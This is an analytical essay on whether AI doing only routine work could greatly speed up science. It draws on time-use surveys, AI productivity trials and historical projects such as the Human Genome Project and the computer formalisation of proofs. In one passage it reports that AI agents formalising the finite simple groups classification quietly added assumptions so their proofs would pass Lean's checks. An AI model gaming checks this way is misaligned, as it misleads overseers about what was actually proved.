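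They had in mind tasks such as curing cancer or the Manhattan Project, which took three years to produce an atomic bomb. Such tasks have vastly more ways to fail than to succeed. People can define them only by their outcome, because nobody knows which actions will achieve it. This is like asking a baker for a cake without providing a recipe. People can say that a cancer treatment should remove every cancer cell and leave the patient otherwise unharmed, but they can't specify the steps for doing so.

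Such projects also run into varied obstacles that nobody predicted. Researchers may have to judge which data in a messy debate are real, learn a skill they lack, or find an approach that doesn't need it. Money may be scarce at one stage and knowledge at another. Much of the work is also serial, because discoveries change what the project should do next.

Barnett and Gillen therefore argued that AI that can only do simpler jobs, such as writing fairly simple code, could be both safe and economically useful but couldn't speed up research dramatically. It would be unable to design novel experiments, work out theories from data, draw the right conclusions from patterns or invent new ways of framing a problem. Their standard was a 30-fold speed-up. They reasoned that an AI that achieved it would be doing 97 percent of the work and could very likely do effectively all of it.

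If this argument is right, AI can't provide most of the benefit while people provide the novelty. But some parts of the argument are more convincing than others.

### Can people break an outcome into jobs?

Drexler's approach is to break goals that don't specify what to do, such as curing a cancer, into tasks that do, such as measuring how strongly 500 compounds bind to a particular protein. Barnett and Gillen are surely right that nobody can list all the tasks at the start. But people can set the next few tasks after each discovery, and AI systems can do those.

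The drawback is that this takes people's time. Suppose that 100 times during a three-year project, people must spend a day studying the results and deciding what comes next. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the project would still take 100 days, so it could run at most about 11 times as fast as before. With 500 such decisions, it could run only about twice as fast. The number of decisions people have to make may therefore matter more than how hard each one is.

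AI could make some of these decisions too, but it would then need to understand the whole project. Someone sympathetic to Barnett and Gillen's general view gave the example of the Apollo program, which would probably have failed if its scientists had been unable to examine and refine how they did research. Drexler would assign this work to managers, or to services that help them. It is hard to see how a manager, human or AI, could do it well by following a fixed procedure.

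Critics of the argument have noted that chess programs pursue checkmate without considering the world beyond the board, and suggested that an AI could perhaps design a fusion reactor inside a simulation in the same way. One critic accepted that a system that did all of science would have to act in the real world, but thought that AI could do a lot of science without doing so. A defender of the report replied that chess is unusual because a program can easily check whether a move is legal and gains nothing from modeling anything except the position. A simulated reactor is similar only as long as the simulation is accurate, and much of science is finding out where existing models are wrong. So the comparison works much better for design within well-understood physics than for research on cancer.

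Gillen later added a review to the online version of *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*. He stood by the arguments but said that he now usually emphasizes that certain tasks require true beliefs about the world. He had previously stressed that they require certain types of goals, and he thinks the two points are ultimately equivalent. The newer framing is easier to reconcile with services, which can use a great deal of knowledge. Drexler argued that a translation service would benefit from deep knowledge of history and chemistry without doing anything other than translating.

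Gillen and Drexler differ more over learning. Gillen thinks of advanced AI as a system that learns and grows as it works. In Drexler's model, developers typically collect experience from many copies of a service and use it to release an improved version, while each copy stays fixed between releases. This suits translation, where new documents resemble earlier ones. It seems less suited to a project in which each experiment depends on what people learned from the last, unless that knowledge can be included in the instructions for the next job.

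### Where the novelty lies

Barnett and Gillen wrote that research that produces genuinely new insights repeatedly runs into "very novel and very diverse obstacles". They gave varied examples but no measurements. In one, the designer of a fusion rocket has to test a producer's steel, and then perhaps renegotiate or switch suppliers. In another, a coding assistant has to track down a strange hardware glitch. In a third, an AI doing mathematics has to invent a formalism that lets people understand its results.

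Only the third obstacle clearly needs a method that nobody has. Manufacturers routinely deal with bad steel, and experienced engineers know how to look for hardware faults. Barnett and Gillen called a task novel if the AI has to do things it wasn't initially trained to do, which includes many things that people do reliably. An AI that could do whatever competent people already know how to do would get past many of these obstacles, even if they were unexpected.

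Large projects, then, probably need the milder kind of novelty throughout and new methods in fewer places. The computer-checked classification of finite simple groups fit this pattern, but it's a favorable case because the project had a written proof to follow. A rare step can still determine how long the work takes, as in Kuhn's example of the moon's orbit, where doing everything else faster would have left astronomers waiting longer for the missing idea.

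Fields also differ in how much they depend on such steps. In a debate about AI safety research, one side held that progress in many fields comes mainly from small improvements that combine easily. For example, better training data helps an AI model whatever its architecture, and one group can work on optimizers while another designs hardware. That side also cited medicine, mechanical engineering and computer chess. The other side answered that somebody has already solved the central problem in these fields, and that small improvements tend to lose their value when a new approach replaces the old one.

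Both could be right about different periods. An engineer in the same discussion described robotics as a series of major obstacles, such as slow processors, weak motors and imprecise gearboxes. Each component held the field back until it was good enough, and after that only small improvements remained. On this view, routine labor would be very valuable in a field that had recently had its breakthrough and much less valuable in one still waiting for it. But as the first side noted, people often don't recognize that the central problem has been solved, so a field might have a lot of useful routine work available without its researchers knowing it.

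### What a 30-fold speed-up leaves for people

Barnett and Gillen's figure of 97 percent comes from the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law. If a project is to take a thirtieth of the time, the steps that people still do at their old speed can fill at most a thirtieth of the original schedule, or 3.3 percent. Even if AI works instantly, it has to do the other 96.7 percent. If it is 100 times as fast as people, it has to do about 97.6 percent, and if it is only 30 times as fast, it has to do everything. In a project the length of the Manhattan Project, people would have about 37 days for all their work.

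The result depends on a higher standard than the debate requires. A tenfold speed-up, the usual threshold for "transformative", would leave people about 110 days. The result also assumes that the remaining steps get no extra help. In Jones's model, where they do, machines with unlimited productivity would need to take over only about 73 percent of human research tasks, rather than 97 percent, to make progress 30 times as fast, although that speed-up is an upper limit and extra people can't always hurry a difficult idea.

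The step from 97 percent of the work to effectively all of it is the weakest part of the argument. It would follow if the last 3 percent were similar to the rest, but the proposal leaves the unusual parts to people. AI systems have so far done better on familiar work than on unusual work. GPT-6 Astra was almost perfect on well-defined physics calculations, while a pre-release version resolved very few open conjectures. The comparison is rough because the subjects and budgets differed, but it gives a reason to expect that an AI could do nearly all of the familiar work in a project and fail at most of the rest.

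AI agents have since solved problems that needed much more than known methods, including Navier–Stokes. This weakens any assumption that AI will remain limited to simpler jobs, but it doesn't show what those jobs would achieve by themselves. The way OpenAI organized the work gives Drexler some support, since no single agent was in charge of the whole effort.

### The projects on their list

Besides the Manhattan Project, Barnett and Gillen listed the Apollo program, the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the Human Genome Project, and the development of quantum mechanics and of modern microbiology. They used these examples to illustrate how much work large-scale science takes, and acknowledged that curing cancer might be easier. The list is mixed evidence about how much of such work is novel.

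Quantum mechanics fits their argument best. Physicists had to invent new concepts before they could state the theory, and more calculations with the old ones wouldn't have been enough. Microbiology, counted from the first observation of a microbe, covers centuries of new questions and methods, but also a vast amount of growing, staining and classifying organisms by established techniques. The Manhattan Project and Apollo combined difficult inventions with engineering and administration on an enormous scale.

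Fermat's Last Theorem can support either side of the debate over whether AI can transform science without new ideas. Wiles needed new mathematics to prove it, after others had tried and failed for centuries. Once the proof existed, Claude's job of making it computer-checkable was mostly familiar work. An AI limited to familiar methods is suited to that job, but not to finding the original proof.

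The Human Genome Project is the example that supports their argument least. Its goal was an outcome, and it took many people years of work, but biologists had a method for sequencing DNA before they started. They improved the method along the way, and much of the labor was applying it on a scale nobody had attempted. AI that could do only familiar work would probably have helped them from the start, although it couldn't have sped up the chemical reactions in their sequencing machines.

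## How much of scientists' and engineers' time goes to routine tasks

Projects like these are unusual, and premise 1 is about work in general, so a more direct test is to look at how ordinary scientists and engineers spend their hours. Most surveys sort those hours by activity, such as coding or attending meetings, and don't record whether anyone already knows a reliable way to do each task. Estimating the routine share therefore means judging the activities one at a time.

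### Paperwork on research grants

Some of the best figures on American academics come from the Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of federal agencies and research institutions that tries to cut the administrative work attached to grants. It surveyed the leaders of federally funded projects in 2005, 2012 and 2018. *The FDP Faculty Burden Survey* (Rockwell, 2009) reports that 6,081 of the 23,325 faculty members invited to the first round answered. The 2012 round covered 99 institutions and drew more than 13,000 answers, a response rate of 26 percent.

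According to the National Academies, respondents in both rounds of the survey said that administrative requirements took 42.3 percent of their research time. The share doesn't seem to have fallen since. Virginia Commonwealth University (2020) reported 44.6 percent for its own investigators, which it called comparable to the survey's overall result.

Nearly all of this work is routine, and in the first survey 97 percent of respondents said that project managers could handle some of it. It is also varied. The Association of American Universities notes that the burden comes from the requirements of many different agencies and offices rather than from a few especially onerous tasks. An AI system that could deal with any agency's forms might therefore help a lot, unlike software that fills in only one form.

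The 42.3 percent figure may be too high, because about three-quarters of the people invited didn't answer and those most annoyed by paperwork may have been the keenest to reply. The surveys also covered only project leaders, who probably do more administration than the students and technicians in their laboratories. But for the leaders, 42.3 percent may well underestimate routine work, since the other 57.7 percent includes tasks such as standard data analysis.

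If AI did all the paperwork instantly, project leaders would have about 1.7 times as much time for research (100 / 57.7). That would be a large gain, but far short of tenfold.

### Sorting a medical scientist's tasks

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* lists 14 tasks of medical scientists from O*NET, a US database of occupations. Epoch AI judged that someone could do 6 of them, including just one of the five most important, by abstract reasoning alone. It defined this as needing only linguistic, logical or mathematical abilities, such as those used to write reports, write code or prove theorems.

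This test differs from asking whether a task is routine. The table compares the two for five of the tasks. The last column is a rough judgment of whether each task meets the definition of routine work.

| Task | Importance score | Abstract reasoning alone? (Epoch AI) | Routine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow safety procedures with toxic materials | 92 | No | Yes, but partly physical |
| Develop new methods and instruments | 78 | No | Often not |
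| Write journal articles | 75 | Yes | Mostly, once the findings are in |
| Write grant applications | 75 | Yes | Partly, since someone must decide what to propose |
| Use equipment such as electron microscopes | 70 | No | Yes, but partly physical |

Epoch AI's test counts tasks that need only reasoning, whether or not they are routine. It excludes following safety procedures, which is very routine work, and includes writing a grant application even if the application contains a completely new idea. The 6 out of 14 is therefore better read as a measure of how much of the job AI could do without hands or equipment, which is closer to premise 2, than as an estimate of how much of the job is routine.

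Even for that purpose, the list is a rough guide. It counts preparing and analyzing cell samples as one task, which fails, although a scientist could prepare the samples and leave the analysis to AI. The scores measure how important tasks are, not how many hours they take, so they don't show how long a medical scientist spends at the microscope. Some of the failures also reflect what AI could do at the time. Epoch AI used GPT-4.5 to sort the tasks of 12 research occupations and put complex computer use in a separate category from abstract reasoning. AI agents have since become much better at using computers, but they still can't do physical lab work such as pipetting.

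### A software developer's week

Software developers do most of their work on computers, so physical tasks are less of an obstacle. For *Time Warp* (2025), Kumar, Goel and colleagues surveyed 484 Microsoft developers in India and the United States in mid-2024, out of 6,000 invited. The developers reported how many hours they spent on each of 16 activities over the previous five working days. Communication and meetings took about 12 percent of their time, coding new features 11 percent, debugging 9 percent, designing systems 6 percent and reviewing colleagues' code 5 percent. These figures are apparently medians, so the 16 shares needn't add up to 100 percent.

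Two software companies found that developers spend a higher share of their time coding. Atlassian's *AI adoption is rising, but friction persists* reports 16 percent. Sonar's *How much time do developers spend actually writing code?* reports 32 percent for writing or improving code, and another 35 percent for maintenance, testing and security. Both companies sell tools to developers, so they have some interest in the answer. But most of the disagreement may come from how the studies categorize work. Kumar and colleagues counted refactoring (tidying existing code), debugging and writing tests separately from coding, and Sonar's "improving code" probably includes some of this.

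Much of a developer's work outside coding is also routine. Somebody already knows how to do most of the 16 activities, including setting up a development environment, documenting code and answering customer support tickets. Debugging is usually routine too, although occasionally a team finds a bug that none of its known methods can fix. Designing a new system is less consistently routine. The routine share of a developer's week is probably well over half, which supports premise 1.

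Some routine work can't be handed over to AI. Meetings are routine in the sense that people know how to hold them, but often the point of a meeting is for particular people to learn something or agree on it. An AI that attends in their place can't do that for them.

### From hours saved to value gained

Suppose a developer codes for a third of the day, and AI makes coding instant. A day's work then fits into two-thirds of a day, so by Amdahl's law the developer gets at most 1.5 times as much done. If coding takes 16 percent of the day, which is Atlassian's figure, the limit is 1.19 times as much.

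The calculation is useful, but it assumes that people will keep dividing their time as they do now. The time people spend on a task isn't necessarily the time it requires. A meeting may last an hour because somebody booked an hour, and a team may write too few tests because it dislikes writing them. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *GenAI and the nature of work* (2025) reports that when a GitHub program increased top developers' use of Copilot, an AI coding assistant, coding's share of their activity rose by 5.4 percent and project management's fell by 10 percent. The developers seem to have asked Copilot some questions instead of asking colleagues, so some of the earlier coordination wasn't strictly necessary.

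The developer could also switch to projects that need more code and fewer meetings. How much this helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, a number saying how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. In a standard economic model, if coding takes a share s of the day and the elasticity σ is below one, instant coding multiplies the value of a day's work by at most

(1 / (1 − s))^(1 / (1 − σ))

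If s is one-third, the limit is 1.5 when the elasticity σ is 0, meaning nothing can substitute for anything else, and 2.25 when σ is 0.5. There is no limit when σ is 1 or more.

A second mistake is to equate a task's share of time with its share of value. An hour spent deciding what to build can determine whether the next hundred hours are worth anything. The mistake gets worse once people have AI, because they start doing tasks that weren't worth doing before. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, illustrates this with an engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between documents and pull requests, which are proposed changes to code. Each document takes one hour, and each pull request takes five hours until AI cuts that to one.

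There are three ways to measure this engineer's gain. The old day's work, four documents and most of a pull request, now takes 4.8 hours, so the engineer does it 1.67 times as fast. The new day's work, four documents and four pull requests, would have taken 24 hours without AI, so the engineer does it 3 times as fast. If the value of the work is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, the day is worth 2.24 times as much as before. The gain in value lies between the other two measures if people know how much AI helps with each task and choose their tasks well, and if doubling all their output doubles its value.

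People tend to think of the new tasks they do with AI, so they overestimate what it is worth to them. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) write that one of them began building personal apps once AI could do it in minutes. Each app would have taken him months without AI, but he had hardly built any before, which suggests that he hadn't thought them worth much effort. They call such work a "Cadillac task".

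Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and PhD students. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. Even the value figures may be too high. METR looked into seven people who claimed gains of at least tenfold, found public examples of work by only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

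### Code written and software released

Output data avoid some of these problems. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a developer who was similarly active in the same week a year earlier, and compared how their output changed. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

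| Measure | Output with AI tools, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Developers saved 180 percent more changes but released only 30 percent more software. That increase, to 1.3 times the previous output, is within the limit of 1.5 times for someone who codes a third of the day but above the limit of 1.19 times based on Atlassian's figure. This suggests either that these developers spent more of their time coding or that the tools also helped with other stages. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort needed at the next. If that elasticity applied to the developer who codes a third of the day, the limit would rise from 1.5 to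 about 1.7 times.

The bottlenecks here include reviewing, testing and releasing code, all of which people know how to do, so they aren't mainly a shortage of new ideas. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article for MIT's business school, Demirer describes some of them as "truly technical and mechanical tasks". The gap between 180 and 30 percent is therefore a problem for premise 2 as things stand, because AI wasn't yet doing enough of the familiar work. It is little evidence of whether a lack of new ideas would limit progress if AI did all of that work.

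Demirer and colleagues also found that more new apps appeared in app stores from mid-2025, but total use of new apps didn't rise, and a growing share of them had almost no users. Perhaps most of the extra apps were poor, or perhaps users need time to discover them. Either way, this is some evidence against premise 3, that far more routine work would produce very large results. The finding doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, where the benefits could be different.

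He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The main estimate of AI's effect, which accounts for changes that affected everyone at the company, was a smaller increase of 46 percent. Two stricter methods gave increases of about 14 and 18 percent, and the 18 percent estimate wasn't statistically significant.

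The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. New features and bug fixes grew faster than maintenance work such as updating documentation, and the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed flat. But He and colleagues had no measure of what the added code accomplished. Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in projects started since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12 percent in older ones.

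The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the company coped mostly by automating review. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to 84 percent. If quality held up, some of the earlier human review was unnecessary, and a bottleneck that had seemed permanent eased within a year. But a low rate of reversals doesn't rule out that the code will be harder to maintain later.

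Most companies seem to have adapted less. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from 718 firms and found that AI agents raised code output by 30 percent and pull requests by 23 percent. Their estimates rule out a gain of more than 12 percent in finished work, measured by the tasks and projects that firms marked as complete. Reviews took longer, and reviewers asked for revisions more often. These figures average over everyone at firms that adopted agents, including people who rarely used them, so they probably understate the effect on frequent users. The company that He and colleagues studied, which put no limit on spending on AI tools, is closer to a best case.

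### Randomized trials

People who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't, so researchers have also run experiments that assign access to AI at random. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, with 4,867 developers. Those with access to AI autocomplete finished 26 percent more tasks. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 6 to 46 percent.

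A much smaller trial became better known because AI seemed to slow people down. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers did 246 tasks on mature projects, with AI allowed on a random selection of the tasks. The developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis, assumes that results would vary between repeated trials about as much as they do in medicine and economics. Under this assumption, a repeat could plausibly find that AI cuts the time by 55 percent, nearly triples it, or does anything in between, so the trial was weak evidence about AI's general effect.

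METR, which had run that trial, published a follow-up in February 2026 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. It estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18 percent for returning developers and 4 percent for new recruits, but both confidence intervals included no effect. METR thought the true gains were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI, and these were likely to be the tasks on which it would have helped most. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to measure how long a task had taken.

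METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (late November 2026) describes a pilot that avoids much of this by giving everyone the same task and an AI model. Participants had eight working hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning AI models. METR randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, or the newer Claude Fable 5. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

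The pilot compares two models, so it doesn't measure the total benefit of AI, and it covers only one well-defined task with an easily measured result. But the newer model made a large difference, so trials of older tools aren't a reliable guide to what AI can do now. Since everyone had the same task, the gain can't have come from people switching to work that AI had made quicker. The pilot also leaves out the time someone would need to decide that the script was worth speeding up.

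## Large routine efforts that changed a science

Premise 3 is that far more routine work would produce very large results. AI has not yet increased the amount of finished work in software development enough to test this well. Historical projects are better tests, because governments, observatories and laboratories have several times carried out a known procedure on a scale nobody had tried before.

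### Tables computed by hand

In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony had to produce a very large set of logarithmic and trigonometric tables for the new metric system, which divided the right angle into 100 parts instead of 90. He had read Adam Smith's account of a pin factory, where each worker performs one small step, and organized the calculation the same way. Charles Babbage described this division of labor in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832). Five or six mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight skilled calculators turned the formulas into starting numbers and instructions, and 60 to 80 other people did the rest by adding and subtracting.

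This worked because of the method of differences. The squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 differ by 3, 5 and 7, and each difference is 2 more than the one before. Anyone who can add can continue the list by adding 2 to 7 to get 9, then adding 9 to 16 to get 25. Logarithms don't follow such a rule exactly, but they come close enough over a short stretch. The skilled calculators worked out where each stretch began and what its differences were, and they could check the finished sheets without redoing them. According to Babbage, nine-tenths of the people doing the sums knew no arithmetic beyond what the sums required, and they usually made fewer mistakes than those who knew more.

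De Prony's tables filled 17 large volumes, but hardly anyone used them. Printing stopped when France's paper currency collapsed, and a shortened version came out only in 1891. The tables also used decimal angles, which never caught on. So this very large amount of accurate routine work had almost no direct effect on science. Its main legacy was the idea that a machine could do the adding, and Babbage cited the tables when he proposed his difference engine in 1822.

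The Mathematical Tables Project began in New York in 1938 to employ people who had lost their jobs in the Depression. At its peak it had about 450 human computers. Gertrude Blanch, a mathematician, wrote worksheets that reduced each calculation to single steps of arithmetic. The project published 28 volumes of tables, did navigation calculations during the Second World War, and supplied much of the material for the *Handbook of Mathematical Functions* (1964), which scientists and engineers relied on for decades.

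In 1947 its staff also carried out one of the first large tests of the simplex method, which George Dantzig had just invented for finding the best solution to a problem with many constraints. Nine clerks with desk calculators spent a combined 120 or so working days using it to find the cheapest adequate diet from a list of 77 foods. The answer cost $39.69 a year, 24 cents less than the diet the economist George Stigler had found by trial and judgment. The clerks did not help invent the method, but their calculations showed that it worked on a problem of realistic size.

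### The Harvard star catalogue

Edward Pickering, who directed the Harvard College Observatory from 1877 to 1919, employed more than 80 women to measure and classify stars on photographic plates. A prism in front of the telescope spread the light of every star in view into a spectrum, so one plate could hold hundreds of spectra. Annie Jump Cannon sorted them into a sequence of types that astronomers still use. Between 1911 and 1915 she classified most of the 225,300 stars in the *Henry Draper Catalogue*, at up to three a minute.

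Astronomers soon used the catalogue for much more than looking up stars. Henry Norris Russell plotted Harvard's spectral types against the stars' true brightness and found that most stars lie along a narrow band, which became the starting point for theories of how stars age. In 1925 Cecilia Payne combined the Harvard spectra with a new theory of how heat strips electrons from atoms, and showed that stars consist mostly of hydrogen. Both steps required new ideas, but neither Russell nor Payne could have done much without thousands of consistently classified stars.

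The choice of categories also mattered. Antonia Maury, another member of Pickering's staff, had devised a more detailed scheme that recorded how sharp the lines in each spectrum were. Her scheme was slow to apply, and the main catalogue left out line sharpness. The Danish astronomer Ejnar Hertzsprung realized that Maury's sharp-lined stars were giants, and complained to Pickering that ignoring the difference was like classifying whales with fish. Even if Cannon had classified twice as many stars under the simpler scheme, the catalogue would still have lacked that information.

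### Whether Leavitt's discovery was routine

Henrietta Leavitt's job at Harvard was to find stars that vary in brightness by comparing photographic plates taken on different nights. In 1908 she published a list of 1,777 of them in the Magellanic Clouds, two small galaxies near our own. She had worked out the period of variation for only 16 of the stars in the Small Cloud, and remarked that the brighter ones had longer periods. By 1912 she had periods for 25, ranging from just over a day to 127 days, and the relation between period and brightness was close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Stars with three times the period were about 2.5 times as bright.

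This gave astronomers a way to measure distance. They could work out a star's true brightness from its period, and light weakens with the square of distance, so a star that looks 100 times fainter than another with the same period must be ten times as far away. Hertzsprung made the first estimate of the distance scale in 1913. In the 1920s Edwin Hubble found stars of this kind in the Andromeda nebula and concluded that it lies far outside the Milky Way.

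Leavitt's measurements were routine, but it is harder to say whether her discovery was. The pattern was easy to see once the 16 stars were in a table, and a program that tested every pair of columns in every catalogue for a correlation would have found it. But no one had asked Leavitt to look for a relation between brightness and period. The correlation also means little unless one realizes that all the stars in the Cloud are at nearly the same distance from Earth, so the ones that look brighter really are brighter. The relation would have been much harder to spot among stars at different distances.

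So noticing the pattern was probably close to routine, unlike understanding what it was good for. An AI system doing the same cataloguing today would need permission to report things outside its instructions, and somebody would have to read the reports. Leavitt had little freedom to follow up her own finding. Pickering moved her to standardizing the brightness scale, and Payne later wrote that this decision had probably set back the study of variable stars by decades.

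### The human genome

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 and aimed to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA. Its planners allowed 15 years and $3 billion. It finished in 2003 and cost $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars.

Sequencing machines could read only several hundred letters of DNA at a time. Laboratories therefore copied the human genome in overlapping fragments of about 150,000 letters, worked out where each fragment belonged, and divided them among 20 centers in six countries. Each center broke its fragments into small random pieces, read every part several times, and used software to join the pieces where they overlapped. The repeated readings also exposed mistakes. At full speed, the centers together read 1,000 letters a second, day and night.

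Biologists couldn't have sequenced the human genome by repetition alone at 1990 prices, when a finished letter of DNA cost several dollars. At $5 each, its 3 billion letters would have cost $15 billion. Frederick Sanger published the basic chemistry in 1977, but early users read the results by eye from photographic film. Automated sequencers replaced reading by eye in the late 1980s, and better machines removed much of the remaining handwork in 1998. By late 2002, a finished letter cost less than 9 cents.

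Shotgun assembly, which joins random pieces of DNA by their overlaps, was as important as the sequencing machines. In 1995 a team that included Craig Venter used it to assemble the whole genome of a bacterium without mapping it first. The technique let biologists replace some slow, skilled mapping with much more DNA reading and computation. This kind of invention is especially relevant to the claim about AI because it turns work that is hard to scale into work that is easy to scale.

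The National Human Genome Research Institute, which led the American part of the Human Genome Project, has since tracked the cost of sequencing a human-sized genome.

| Date | Cost per genome | Fall since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95 million | |
| October 2007 | $7.1 million | 13-fold |
| October 2015 | $1,245 | 5,700-fold |
| May 2022 | $525 | 2.4-fold |

Until the end of 2007, these figures cover Sanger's chemistry, which the centers kept refining. The centers then switched to a different chemistry that reads millions of fragments at once. Roughly, practice, scale and small improvements account for the 13-fold fall, and the new chemistry accounts for most of the rest. The split isn't clean, because the earlier labor made the later invention more useful. The new machines at first read very short fragments, which are much easier to place if a complete genome already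 exists to compare them with. The institute's figures also leave out the cost of developing the technology.

Inventions then made far more routine work affordable. UK Biobank, a British health study, has sequenced about 490,000 people. This would have cost about $47 trillion at the 2001 price and about $260 million at the 2022 price. Faster mental work alone could not plausibly have reduced the cost that much, because much of it was for chemicals and machines.

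More of the same sequencing couldn't complete the human genome. About 8 percent was still missing in 2003, mostly stretches that repeat the same sequence many times, so short fragments from them look alike. Biologists filled these gaps only in 2022, with machines that read much longer pieces of DNA.

The Human Genome Project probably sped up the search for disease genes more than tenfold. Researchers had taken ten years, from 1983 to 1993, to get from a rough location for the Huntington's disease gene to the gene itself. With the full sequence, they could look up every known gene in a region in minutes. They also learned that people have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, when many had expected about 100,000. Medicine gained less at first, because finding a gene is only one step toward a treatment. Francis Collins, who had led the American effort, judged in 2010 that the effects on patient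 care had so far been modest.

### Volunteers and a million galaxies

By 2007 the Sloan Digital Sky Survey had photographed nearly a million galaxies across much of the northern sky. Astronomers wanted to know which were spirals and which were smooth ellipses, but software of the time was bad at telling them apart. Kevin Schawinski, a graduate student at Oxford, had sorted 50,000 by eye. He and his colleagues then put the pictures on a website, Galaxy Zoo, and asked the public to sort the rest. Within a day visitors were making 70,000 classifications an hour. In the first year about 150,000 people made more than 50 million classifications, so dozens of people looked at each galaxy, and the majority's choice usually matched that of professional astronomers.

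Using many volunteers didn't remove every error. They reported more spirals turning counterclockwise than clockwise, which would have been a startling fact about the universe. When the astronomers showed them mirror images of the same galaxies, they still reported more counterclockwise spirals. The volunteers shared a bias, much as copies of one AI model share errors, so adding more volunteers wouldn't have helped, and the astronomers needed a specific test to detect it.

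The project's best-known discoveries came from outside the classification task. Hanny van Arkel, a Dutch schoolteacher, asked about a strange glowing smudge near one galaxy, which turned out to be a huge cloud of gas lit by a galactic core that has since faded. Other volunteers collected pictures of small, round, green objects, and astronomers found that these "green peas" were compact galaxies forming stars unusually fast. The website's buttons had no option for either, and volunteers reported them on a discussion forum, where people who had looked at thousands of ordinary galaxies could point out the odd ones.

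### Turning known proofs into code

For decades, mathematicians have rewritten proofs so that computers can check them, but the work was very slow. Georges Gonthier's team spent six years, ending in 2012, rewriting the 255-page proof of one theorem about groups. AI agents have now rewritten far longer proofs in weeks, the clearest current example of routine mental labor at great scale.

In the 11-day run on Fermat's Last Theorem, one researcher directed dozens of agents, which wrote roughly 6 billion tokens (Martin, 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*). The agents repeatedly split the theorem into smaller statements and proved those. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before an agent tried to prove it, which caught several false ones early. The only mathematics people wrote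 during the run was the one-line statement of the theorem, but the agents adapted 106 files from earlier projects and built on Mathlib, a library of computer-checked mathematics that volunteers have assembled over many years.

The first attempts failed. Anthropic reports that the agents lost track of what they had already proved and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that stores every statement in a shared graph and shows which ones are ready to work on. So even this project needed a better way to organize the work.

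In a later experiment, 1,000 agents proved the theorem again in 28.7 hours without that platform or a researcher's direction. Martin notes that they used a third as many tokens and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. They ran a newer model and started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas from the first run, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding agents. But it suggests that a job of this kind takes far fewer tokens once somebody has worked out how to divide it.

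A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), describes the 24 days of work on the classification of finite simple groups. Axiom's staff drew up a plan with 108 milestones and about 380 tasks, which the agents claimed from a list. Early on, agents often proved a statement by quietly adding an assumption that made it easier. Lean accepted these proofs because they were valid given the assumption, and Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines built on them. On October 13, dozens of agents wrote code all day but completed only one milestone. The remaining problems were too large. Progress resumed after people split them into smaller tasks and required agents to explain how the pieces would fit together.

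### Errors in the published proofs

Most of the 34 notable discrepancies that Axiom resolved were local. In one, a book stated that two quantities were always equal, and an agent found a group for which they weren't. Replacing the equality with an inequality corrected the statement, but a later argument relied on the equality and also had to be repaired.

The most serious problem was in John Walter's 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, explains that the theorem is true but its proof depended on a false assertion. Walter had assumed that a certain operation on groups in one family always leads back to the same family. The agents found a case where it doesn't.

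Nobody could fix this by translating more carefully. 凤凰网 reports that Axiom consulted Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two experts on the original classification, and that a theory Solomon had proposed in 1976 gave the key idea for another route. The agents then constructed and proved a new theorem to complete that route. Mathematicians at Axiom later found a shorter route that didn't need the new theorem, so the theorem may have been less necessary than it seemed.

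### What mathematics gained

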